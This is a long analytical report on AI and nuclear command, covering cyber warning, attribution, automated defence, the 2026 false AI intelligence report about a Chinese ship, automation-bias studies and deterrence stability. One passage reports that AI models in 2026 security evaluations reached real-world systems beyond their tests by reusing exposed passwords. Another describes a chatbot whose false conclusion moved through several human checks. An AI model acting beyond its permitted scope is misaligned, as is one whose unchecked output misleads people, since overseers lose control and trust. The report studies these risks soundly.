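Late information is the main source of error. *FORGE* (2026) cites research showing that scores are often low or missing when the US government adds a serious flaw to its list of exploited flaws. *Ties at the Top* (2026) points out that the listing date does not show when exploitation began, so attackers may already have been using the flaw for some time. A score that rises just before the listing can therefore look like a successful forecast even if the attacks had already started.

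Attacks by skilled spies are especially hard to forecast because they can use unpublished flaws. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated that attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before a fix was available (Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026)). A high score in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) means only that someone will probably use the flaw, and doesn't indicate whether a particular state is about to attack a missile-warning network.

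Defenders can also use language models to find flaws before attackers do. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a pilot in which nine British government organisations scanned their public code for a month. The teams reported 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each, and fixed all the critical ones. Some findings were already known, and the models produced possible flaws much faster than staff could check them for false positives. For a military network, fixing a flaw early has a great advantage over predicting its use, because defenders do not need to know who might attack or when.

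### Detecting an intrusion

Older detection software looks for known malicious files or addresses. Newer tools use machine learning to model normal activity on a network and flag departures from it, such as an account that suddenly copies thousands of files at night. Language models can then group related alerts and explain them to an analyst. Network security was the only AI project General Cotton described in his 2025 testimony on protecting NC3, so it may be the use of AI closest to nuclear command.

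Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms because a network produces so many events. If a network logs 50 million harmless events a day and the detector wrongly flags one in a million, analysts will get 50 false alarms a day. Raising the detection threshold would reduce that number, but it would also make it harder to find a patient intruder who behaves like an ordinary user.

Intruders can stay hidden for weeks or months. In cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time to detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before but far below 146 in 2015, according to a summary reposted by Fixed Intel. Victims found the breach themselves in 52% of cases, and outsiders told them in 34%. Cases of espionage and of North Koreans posing as IT workers lasted much longer, about 122 days, according to Endigest's summary. Spies often hide on routers and similar devices that lack monitoring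 software.

These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so the true times are probably longer. They also predate the most capable models of 2026, and defenders may be faster now. But GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over the simulated network. If attackers can do the same on real networks, a team that takes 14 days to notice will usually be too late. AISI's test included no security team, so it does not show whether an alert one would have caught the model.

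### Attributing an intrusion

To identify an attacker, investigators compare malicious code with earlier samples, trace the computers used in the attack, and consider who had a motive. Technical evidence may identify the computers fairly quickly, but proving that a government ordered the attack often requires secret intelligence, such as an intercepted message or a human source. Machine learning can search for similarities in code, and a language model can summarise the case, but neither can provide a human source inside a foreign government.

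Governments have usually taken weeks or months to name a culprit:

| Attack | Became public | US government named the culprit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014 (North Korea) | 25 days |
| SolarWinds, a large espionage campaign | 13 December 2020 | 15 April 2021 (Russia) | 123 days |
| Viasat, a satellite internet network | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022 (Russia) | 75 days |

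Officials may know who was behind an attack before they formally blame anyone. In January 2021, for example, American agencies had already described the SolarWinds intruders as probably Russian. The timing of formal blame depends on diplomacy as well as investigation, so faster software would not necessarily shorten the delays by much.

The main source of error is blaming the wrong attacker, and attackers sometimes encourage this. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korean hackers, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers. Software that identifies attackers by looking for similar code is an obvious target for such tricks. It also learns from past attributions, most of which people outside government cannot confirm, so it may repeat old mistakes with high confidence.

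AI may also make attribution harder. According to the NCSC, attackers in late 2026 were using widely available hacking software with cheap open models. If state hackers and criminals use the same tools, similarities in code and technique are weaker evidence of who is responsible. There appears to be no public test of how often an AI system correctly identifies the state behind an attack.

### Responding to an intrusion

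Simple automated responses are already common, such as blocking a suspicious login according to a fixed rule. AI agents could also isolate computers, change passwords, reroute traffic and write fixes, choosing the order themselves. Britain's planned Cyber Shield would use agents to find and repair weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, and Computer Weekly reports that they might act without human intervention.

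Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, is sceptical that such systems are ready. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), he argues that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds, but a defender's often does not, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an undetected intruder. Failure can also do more harm to the defender. Martin, reporting Chismon's argument, explains that a failed attack may only waste the attacker's time, while a bad security update can shut down the system it was supposed to protect.

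The main concern is therefore that AI will respond harmfully to harmless activity. The Five Eyes agencies add in their guidance that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). Chismon recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising intelligence for analysts, and calls safe autonomous response an unsolved problem. His agency is developing Cyber Shield, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

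### Why cyber warning differs from missile warning

Intruders probe military networks all the time, so finding one is weak evidence that war is coming, whereas a missile attack on the United States would be unprecedented. Intruders are also harder to trace than missiles. A satellite that detects a missile also shows roughly where it came from, but an intruder can work through hijacked computers in several countries.

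Spying on a network and preparing to attack it can look the same until just before the attack. Both require secret access, a map of the network, and usually a way back in. An intruder who has spent six months copying files from a satellite ground station may use the same access to shut it down. Sending the command might take seconds, and defenders might have no earlier sign that the intruder's purpose had changed.

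Cyber defence also lacks a good equivalent of dual phenomenology. Two detection tools may seem to confirm each other when both rely on the same activity logs, which an intruder with administrative control may be able to alter. The best independent check may come from outside the network, for example from an intelligence source or a radar that still works when a satellite feed goes down.

Intrusions can still be signs of war. Russia disabled thousands of Viasat modems about an hour before its troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. An analyst who dismissed every intrusion as routine spying would have missed the importance of this one. But even a correct warning would have come far too late for Ukraine to do much about the invasion. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of thousands of wind turbines in Germany, which had nothing to do with the war.

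### When spying looks like preparation for a nuclear strike

The danger is greatest in networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. One risk is that a state attacks such a network to gain an advantage in a conventional war, and its opponent mistakes the attack for preparation for nuclear use. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls this "misinterpreted warning" in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018).

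Suppose that Russia and NATO are fighting a conventional war in the Baltic region. Detection software finds an intruder in a ground station that processes data from the American infrared satellites, which serve both regional missile defence and nuclear warning. American officials can think of at least four explanations:

- Russia is spying on the satellites' performance.
- Russia is preparing to disrupt NATO's regional missile defences.
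- Russia is preparing to blind the United States before a nuclear strike.
- Another state or a criminal group is responsible.

The files on the compromised computers might look identical in all four cases, and the officials' assessment depends heavily on how unusual they think such an intrusion is. As a made-up example, suppose they put the chance that Russia is preparing a nuclear strike at 1 in 1,000, and think a state preparing one would have a 90% chance of breaking into the station. If they think the chance of an intrusion without such a plan is 30%, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of a planned strike only to about 0.3%. If they wrongly put that figure at 1%, the probability rises to about 8%. A government that underestimates routine spying will therefore find an intrusion much more frightening than it should.

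An automated defence system now isolates the ground station to stop the intruder from reaching other computers. This is sensible for security, but it cuts off some of the satellite data to the warning centre. If officers there do not know why, they may treat the outage as a sign of attack, as NORAD was once prepared to do in a crisis. The United States sends bombers to other airfields as a precaution. Russian satellites detect the movement, and Russian commanders raise their own alert level. American officials may take that as confirmation of their original fear.

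People could stop this sequence at several points. Security staff could tell the warning centre that they had cut the connection, radars could show that no missiles were coming, and a backup station could restore the data. Russian leaders could also deny planning a strike, though few Americans would believe them in the middle of a war. There is no public record of an intrusion causing a nuclear alert, and the scenario requires several failures in a row.

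Official policies suggest that governments would take such an intrusion unusually seriously. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review included attacks on command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might justify a nuclear response. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use if enemy action against critical sites would disrupt Russian nuclear retaliation. Neither document makes clear whether spying inside such a network would count.

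During a crisis, officials can easily misjudge who is behind a cyber attack. In 1998, someone broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, and the timing led some officials to suspect the Iraqi government. Investigators found that the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. The computers were unclassified and had no role in nuclear warning, so nuclear war was never a possibility.

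### Defence at home and retaliation abroad

Automated defence inside one's own network is generally much safer than automated retaliation outside it. A defender can lock out an intruder without identifying it, but a government must know whom to hit before it retaliates, and attribution is slow and sometimes wrong. An attacker may also be working through a hospital's computers in a country uninvolved in the dispute. If software strikes back at those computers, the victim will see an unprovoked attack.

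Public plans for AI in cyber defence focus on its safer uses. The Five Eyes statement does not propose retaliation, and British descriptions of Cyber Shield cover finding weaknesses and defending networks. Secret programmes might go further. Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told *Wired* in 2014 that the agency was developing a system called MonsterMind that could strike back automatically. No published document confirms this, and there is no public evidence that anyone ever used the system.

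But the scenario shows that defence at home can also create risk if it interrupts warning data. The NCSC suggests judging automated actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Locking one office laptop raises little concern on any of these criteria, since someone can unlock it an hour later. Isolating a satellite ground station during a war is far more serious because of its criticality and impact, even if someone can easily reconnect it. As a simple precaution, the software could notify the warning centre before or as it acts, so that nobody there mistakes the outage for an attack.

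AI agents also make it harder to be sure that an action will stay inside the network. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. These models were taking part in hacking tests, so a defensive agent with narrower instructions and permissions might behave better. But an agent that can pursue an intruder from one computer to the next needs firm technical limits on where it can go, because another government could not know that the agent had entered networks in its country by mistake.

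### Do cyber attacks lead to escalation?

Sceptics argue that fears of escalation are exaggerated, because most cyber attacks have limited, temporary effects and states seldom respond to them with force. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but only for a few hours. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and did not go to war. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. The cyber attack seems to have given the United States a way to respond without escalating.

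Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan explain this pattern in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019). A serious attack takes long preparation and depends on access that the defender may discover and close. Its effects are hard to predict and often modest, so a leader who wants to respond quickly and forcefully often has no suitable cyber weapon ready. Slow attribution can also help prevent escalation, since tempers may cool before anyone knows whom to blame.

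One exception is Israel's bombing of a building in Gaza in May 2019 that it said housed Hamas hackers, though the two sides were already exchanging fire. The larger weakness in the sceptical case is that there is no publicly known cyber attack on a nuclear power's warning network during a war with another nuclear power. Evidence from cyber attacks that cut power or stole files may be a poor guide to what would happen in such a war. Even a temporary disruption could be extremely dangerous, because a missile could complete its whole flight during half an hour without satellite data.

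The AI capabilities of 2026 most weaken the sceptics' argument that cyber attacks take a long time to prepare. If a model can take over a hardened network in less than a day for $168, a government may be able to prepare an attack during a crisis instead of months before it. Small states and criminal groups may also be able to attack targets that were previously beyond them, so there would be more suspects after any intrusion. AISI's test does not prove that a model could do the same to a defended military network, but the assumption that attacks are always slow and difficult is less safe than it was in 2019.

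The other parts of the case have held up better. The models in AISI's test gained control of a network but did not have to cause lasting damage, so the results do not show that the effects of cyber attacks have become more permanent. The NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but very likely to increase their speed and scale (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). A government that would not have risked war over a cyber attack in 2019 does not become willing just because its hackers work faster.

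A larger number of intrusions could still raise the risk by itself. If each intrusion that officials discovered in a warning network had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a nuclear scare, ten a year would cause a scare about once in a thousand years. A thousand a year would create about a 10% chance of a scare each year. But the chance per intrusion would probably fall, because officials who found an intruder every day would worry less about each one. They would be less likely to panic over a spy, but also less likely to notice an intruder who was preparing to disable the network.

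## Do human checks catch AI errors in time?

Human checks sometimes catch AI errors in time, but they work best when people have hours to compare the AI's output with other evidence. A missile warning allows only minutes. In spring 2026 the US military was about to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had written with a chatbot. Officials found the mistake when aircraft were already in the air. Official promises of human control would not have helped much, since people were involved at every stage and several of them passed the error along.

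### The Chinese ship

While the United States was at war with Iran, an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September 2026, in Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

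The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report. The report circulated within the military, which began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board and planes took off. Just before the operation, officials examined the intelligence behind the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding.

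All of this rests on anonymous sources. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. The extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) shows that the more dramatic details come from fewer sources. Two sources described the boarding party. One of them and another person described the aircraft. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's request for comment.

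Several important facts are still not public:

- the name of the ship and what it was really carrying
- which chatbot the analyst used, and why it went wrong
- whether a supervisor approved the report before it went out
- how much time passed between the report and the planned boarding
- what made officials look again

The remedy depends on what caused the error. The chatbot may have invented the cargo (a hallucination), misread a genuine entry in the manifest, or repeated a mistake in the intercepts. Brittiney V (2026), in a partisan newsletter, states as fact that the model drifted towards the most dramatic story available, but nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer.

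Retellings also changed who caught the mistake. CNN's original story credits officials who examined a special operations analyst's report. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst, as if the author had corrected their own report.

The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one person's judgement. Boarding a Chinese ship by force would have been a serious act against a nuclear-armed state, but it might not have led to fighting. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that American special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized Chinese components thought to be bound for Iran's missile programme. That raid did not lead to war, but the ship may not have been Chinese.

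Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also asked whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. Their letter relies on press reports and uses the phrase "potential AI-hallucination", so it does not confirm CNN's account. The Pentagon does not appear to have replied publicly.

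### Where the checks failed

| Stage | What happened | Did it stop the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst reads the chatbot's answer | The analyst accepted it | No |
| The analyst writes the report | AI put the claim into the standard format | No, and its origin became harder to see |
| Someone reviews the report before release | Not public | No, if there was a review |
| Other officers receive the report | They began preparing to intercept the ship | No |
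| Officials examine the underlying intelligence | They found the use of AI and the wrong cargo | Yes, just before the boarding |

The analyst's mistake looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The officers who received the report probably made a different mistake. Most of them presumably thought they were trusting a colleague, because officials seem to have learned of the chatbot only when they investigated the report. A course on the dangers of AI would have done little for these officers, because they had no reason to think it applied to this report.

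The standard format normally saves busy officers from judging every document from scratch, because it is a rough sign that somebody has done a certain amount of work. A language model can produce the format without the work, which makes the sign much less reliable even when the model is usually right.

### Success or luck?

A supporter of the present arrangements could fairly say that human oversight succeeded, because nobody boarded the ship. Military units often prepare for an operation while others are still confirming the intelligence, and an aircraft can turn back. Bomber crews also started their engines during the false alarm of June 1980, but Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had kept the machine's error under control.

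The other reading is that the outcome was lucky. No one caught the error until the last moment, and CNN reported that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Schuler notes that organisations use different tools and safety procedures. Another command might therefore have gone ahead with the boarding.

Which reading is right depends mostly on why the officials looked again. A rule requiring them to examine the original intelligence before boarding a foreign ship would probably have caught the error on another day as well, but one officer's chance suspicion might not have. It is unclear from CNN's account which happened. Even on the favourable reading, every check before the last one missed the error, and relying on the last check is a poor way to run a system that handles many reports. As a hypothetical example, if 20 false reports a year got as far as this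 one did and the last check caught 95% of them, one a year would still lead to an operation.

Nobody outside the government knows how common these errors are. Sommer (2026) reposted a newsletter saying that a CNN source described such hallucinations as not isolated, but this is second-hand and gives no count. Reported near misses are also an unrepresentative sample, because errors that a colleague catches at once rarely reach a reporter, and errors that nobody catches may never be recognised.

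Human checks failed completely before the strike on the school in Minab, in the same war, which killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two central failures: people missed an intelligence analyst's note, and computer systems did not share data. The senators' letter says instead that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data, though the two accounts could both be true. If the Los Angeles Times is right, someone had already noticed that the building was a school, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. More reviewers would not have helped unless they had seen the note.

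### Experiments on automation bias

In a 1999 study of automation bias, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them showed it was wrong.

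The second result is more worrying for early warning. A second source of information did not protect most of the students because they did not use it. But the students were not trained pilots and had nothing at stake, so the percentages should not be applied to officers at NORAD.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment in a military setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. This measured how readily people gave up their own judgement.

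People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. Task difficulty, self-confidence, and the description of the AI's testing also made a difference. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, not officers in a command centre, and the experiment provides little evidence of how people behave under fear or fatigue.

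Still, the pattern raises a concern about the Pentagon's plans. Hegseth's AI strategy aims to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models, at all classification levels. Many of them will presumably have only a little knowledge of AI.

In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether a moderate amount of training solves the problem (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

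| Chatbot's recommendations | Doctors' average diagnostic score |
|---|---|
| No inserted errors | 84.9% |
| Errors in three of six cases | 73.3% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial was small and involved medicine rather than intelligence work, but the doctors' task was quite close to the ship analyst's, since both are professionals who read a fluent answer and decide whether to believe it. The doctors could also consult ordinary reference sources and were free to ignore the chatbot.

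A partial explanation comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), in which Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 office workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own skills reported more. The workers were describing their own habits, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. If the relationship holds, better models could make checking worse, because people have good reason to trust a tool that is nearly always right and then get little practice at catching its errors.

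### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two well-documented military cases come from the invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them with rules written by engineers. It did not use machine learning.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the classification criteria in the Patriot's computer covered missiles from around the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The jet's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could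 not see the wider air traffic.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time learning to recognise false alarms. The inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have been a useful check, much as it was for the Russian radar crews in 1995, but a crew that waits when the missile is real may die.

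On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers to be made ready, not to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without the further human decision that the people involved had expected.

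The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system had engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so even a small rate of misclassification would produce some false alarms. The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks. It recommended more operator involvement and changes to software, displays and training.

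### When the AI is outside the nuclear system

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, thinks errors of this kind could reach nuclear decisions indirectly. In his article for the Arms Control Association, he argues that leaders in a crisis rely not only on NC3 but also on conventional sensors, ordinary intelligence reports and general-purpose computer networks, and that AI is spreading through all of these. Even if a state kept AI out of NC3 entirely, its president could still feel sure of something false because AI had shaped the briefing.

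Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". He worried that errors could spread from one system to the next and grow along the way, that decision-makers might not know AI had influenced what they were reading, and that AI agents would make the systems as a whole harder to predict. He writes that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

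Shanahan had no case to cite when he wrote this, and he offers no data on how often people trust machines too much. The ship incident some months later fits his argument well. The analyst worked outside nuclear command, the chatbot's contribution was hidden in a normal-looking report, and the report concerned nuclear weapons and a ship from a nuclear-armed state. The incident did not influence a nuclear decision, so it supports only the earlier steps of his argument.

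Blair says NORAD once gave strategic intelligence as much weight as its sensors. If it still did, a false report like this one and a single faulty sensor could convince it of an attack, even if no sensor or warning computer used AI.

The main objection is that intelligence agencies make such mistakes without AI. In 1993 the United States, relying on human analysts, alleged that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks. China then agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, with Americans present, and the inspectors found no such chemicals.

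Shanahan partly concedes the point, accepting that some of the effects may differ little from those before AI. Comparing the 1993 *Yinhe* affair with the 2026 case suggests that speed is a large part of the difference, because the 1993 dispute lasted long enough for someone to open the containers.

AI can also make separate reports wrong in the same way. If analysts in two commands ask the same model about the same ship, both may repeat its mistake, and their matching reports may look like confirmation. The military's mix of tools gives some protection, because different models may make different errors. That protection is weaker if the tools share an origin, and Brittiney V quotes a former official as telling CNN that the military's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products.

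Shanahan's most practical proposal is to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. The officers planning the boarding would have known what to check if a label had shown that a chatbot identified the cargo. But disclosure loses its value if nearly every report carries the same label, so labels would need to distinguish between tasks such as correcting an analyst's spelling and identifying a ship's cargo.

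Too much suspicion can also lead an officer to dismiss a true warning. In August 2026 Admiral Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that simple AI tools for making fakes were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026).

### Telling leaders how uncertain the AI is

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), an Alan Turing Institute study for the British intelligence community, found that AI can add to the uncertainty already present in intelligence because its outputs are probabilities, its data may be incomplete, and its reasoning is often hard to inspect. It also found that officials who make national security decisions varied greatly in how well they understood the technology.

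These officials trusted AI more to identify events than to explain why they had happened. They were also more willing to believe an AI finding when other sources that did not use AI supported it. Both instincts seem sound. However, the ship's analyst could only have seemed to have such support, because the chatbot had merged the public and secret sources.

The study recommended standard wording for describing AI's limitations, and guidance on when analysts must tell leaders that they used AI. Readers without technical knowledge should be able to understand the main assessment, and details of the system's performance should be available on request. Before especially important meetings, experts could give leaders a short optional briefing on the AI behind the intelligence.

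British analysts use a fixed scale for probability, on which "likely" means roughly 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%. When they rely on AI, this scale can hide a second uncertainty, which is whether the AI read its sources correctly. An analyst may judge it "highly likely" that a cargo is nuclear because a chatbot's answer was worded confidently, without knowing how often that chatbot misreads manifests. A better report would give the probability and add that it depends on an AI's reading of the manifest, which nobody has checked against the original.

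The Turing study looked at how to communicate uncertainty, but did not test whether better wording improves leaders' decisions. Its recommendations also suit a meeting that starts in an hour much better than a missile alert, because no expert could usefully explain a model's error rates in the few minutes a president has to deliberate.

### What a human check needs

The cases suggest that a reviewer needs time, independent information, training, and the authority to refuse. The table compares how well these needs were met in two of the cases and how well they would be met in a nuclear alert.

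| | Chinese ship, 2026 | Tornado, 2003 | Nuclear missile alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not public, but enough to reopen the evidence | About a minute | About seven minutes for the President, by Blair's estimate |
| Independent information | The underlying intelligence | Very little | Radar, if it has reported by then |
| Training in false alarms | Not public | Little | Not public in detail |
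| Authority to stop | Yes, and officials used it | Yes, but the crew saw a threat to themselves | The President can decline to fire |

The time reviewers have for each check depends on their workload as well as on the length of an emergency. Suppose an office has five reviewers who each work eight hours a day, and a proper check takes two hours. Together they can check 20 reports a day. If AI lets analysts write 100 a day, the reviewers must either spend only 24 minutes on each or leave 80 unchecked. Critics made a similar point about targeting at a Washington hearing two days before CNN's story, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

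People also need time to act once they know something is wrong. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes how a US Navy cruiser shot down an American jet after its crew had mistaken friendly aircraft for anti-ship missiles. Someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch with the carrier group did not give an order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The account does not attribute the error to AI, but it shows how long a confused staff can take to act on a correction. A five-minute delay would use up most of the time the President has to think.

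To check an AI's conclusion independently, a reviewer has to use information from outside the AI's reasoning. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure does not count, and neither does reading a second report based on the first. A reviewer checking a claim about a ship's cargo could go back to the manifest. Missile warnings can be checked through dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two types of sensor that detect different physical effects, such as infrared satellites and radar, as long as the display keeps the two readings separate.

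Training should include many cases where the AI is wrong. The doctors in Pakistan had learned about AI's weaknesses and still followed bad advice, and the Patriot crew had practised engaging threats much more than rejecting false ones. An intelligence agency could plant errors in practice reports and count how many its reviewers catch. The exercise would need a large number of errors, because even if reviewers caught all of 30, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for missile tracks.

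An officer's authority to refuse is of little use if using it ends their career. An officer who delays a boarding for an hour may let a real nuclear shipment escape, and Hegseth treats slowness as the greater danger in his strategy. In the nuclear chain of command, a duty officer who doubts an alarm must also be able to say so when the warning teams report their confidence, before the President's briefing begins, because the military must carry out a valid presidential order.

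## Does AI make nuclear deterrence more or less stable?

AI could make nuclear deterrence more or less stable, depending mainly on whether leaders believe that enough of their weapons would survive an attack. If they believe this, they can wait when an alarm sounds, and faster warning gives them more time to check it, but if they doubt it, faster warning may lead them to launch sooner. No public evidence shows that AI can find all the missiles and submarines of a major nuclear power. But Chinese military researchers fear that American AI will make China's missiles much easier to find, and that kind of fear can lead a government to put its weapons on higher alert even if the capability does not exist.

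The debate is still mostly theoretical. Militaries have barely begun to add modern AI to nuclear systems, so Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers it too early to measure its effect on stability. In most of this debate, "AI" means machine learning that interprets sensor data, though some proposed advice tools would probably use language models.

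### Two arguments about decision time

People who expect AI to help reason roughly as follows:

1. Software shortens the time it takes to detect an attack, combine the data and brief leaders.
2. Missiles fly no faster than before, so leaders gain the minutes saved.
3. Leaders use those minutes to check the warning, consult advisers or contact the other government.
4. A mistaken or hurried launch becomes less likely.

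On Blair's timeline, if software cut five minutes from the steps before the President's briefing, the President would have about twelve minutes to think instead of seven. Ground radars cannot detect missiles below the horizon, so they would still pick them up only at minute 10 to 15. All five extra minutes would come before the radar data. The President would still have only two to seven minutes between radar confirmation and the deadline for an order, unless the military also shortened the steps that follow the order.

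The pessimistic argument starts from the same time saving:

1. Rivals adopt AI too, and they use it to plan and carry out attacks as well as to detect them.
2. Each side expects the other to act sooner, and fears losing its weapons or command posts if it waits.
3. Commanders set earlier deadlines and keep their forces on higher alert.
4. The minutes saved go into acting sooner, which leaves less time to catch an error or negotiate.

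Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, warned in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) that people who think they will lose if they hesitate may have "itchier trigger fingers", even though humans remain in control. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, Sethi (2026) writes that speed could be both an asset and a liability. She recalls that President Kennedy chose a naval blockade in the Cuban Missile Crisis because it gave both sides time to find a political solution. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) similarly argue that Cold War proxy conflicts never grew into wars between the great powers partly because leaders had hours to decide.

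The best public figures on how militaries use the time they save come from conventional war. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) cites a report that an operator using Project Maven, the American target-identification software, could approve up to 80 targets an hour instead of 30. This cut the time per target from two minutes to as little as 45 seconds, so the operator used the extra speed to approve more targets rather than to check each one for longer. This supports the pessimists only modestly, because a president facing a missile warning has one decision to make rather than a queue of targets, and has far more reason to use any spare minutes to think.

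### What decides who gets the minutes

AI's effect on stability depends partly on how quickly a state plans to fire. In a June 2025 paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argue that faster, AI-driven warfare is especially dangerous for states that keep forces ready to launch within minutes, as Russia and the United States do. States that store warheads apart from their launchers need longer to fire, which gives people more time to discover a mistake.

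| State | Launch posture | Probable effect of faster warning |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia | Some forces can launch within minutes | More time to think, if leaders do not move their deadlines forward |
| France | No launch-on-warning policy or capability | Small, since no launch depends on the first minutes |
| India | Warheads typically stored apart from launchers | Small, unless it raises its alert level |
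| China | Warheads traditionally stored apart, but the posture may be changing | Depends on whether it adopts launch on warning |

The middle column mostly follows SIPRI, while the last is an inference from the two arguments.

Chernavskikh and Palayer think several layers of authorisation for a nuclear launch could reduce the risk from faulty AI advice. The benefit would be smaller if everyone involved had read the same AI-written summary. In the United States, Russia and France, one leader can order a launch, while China may require a collective decision.

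Launch posture depends on how far a government trusts its forces to survive. American leaders who are confident that their submarines will survive lose fairly little by waiting to see whether an alarm is real. Horowitz applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system fits this pattern, since its designers worried that an American strike would kill the leadership before it could respond. But one Cold War system is weak evidence for a general rule, and Horowitz presents his conclusion as tentative.

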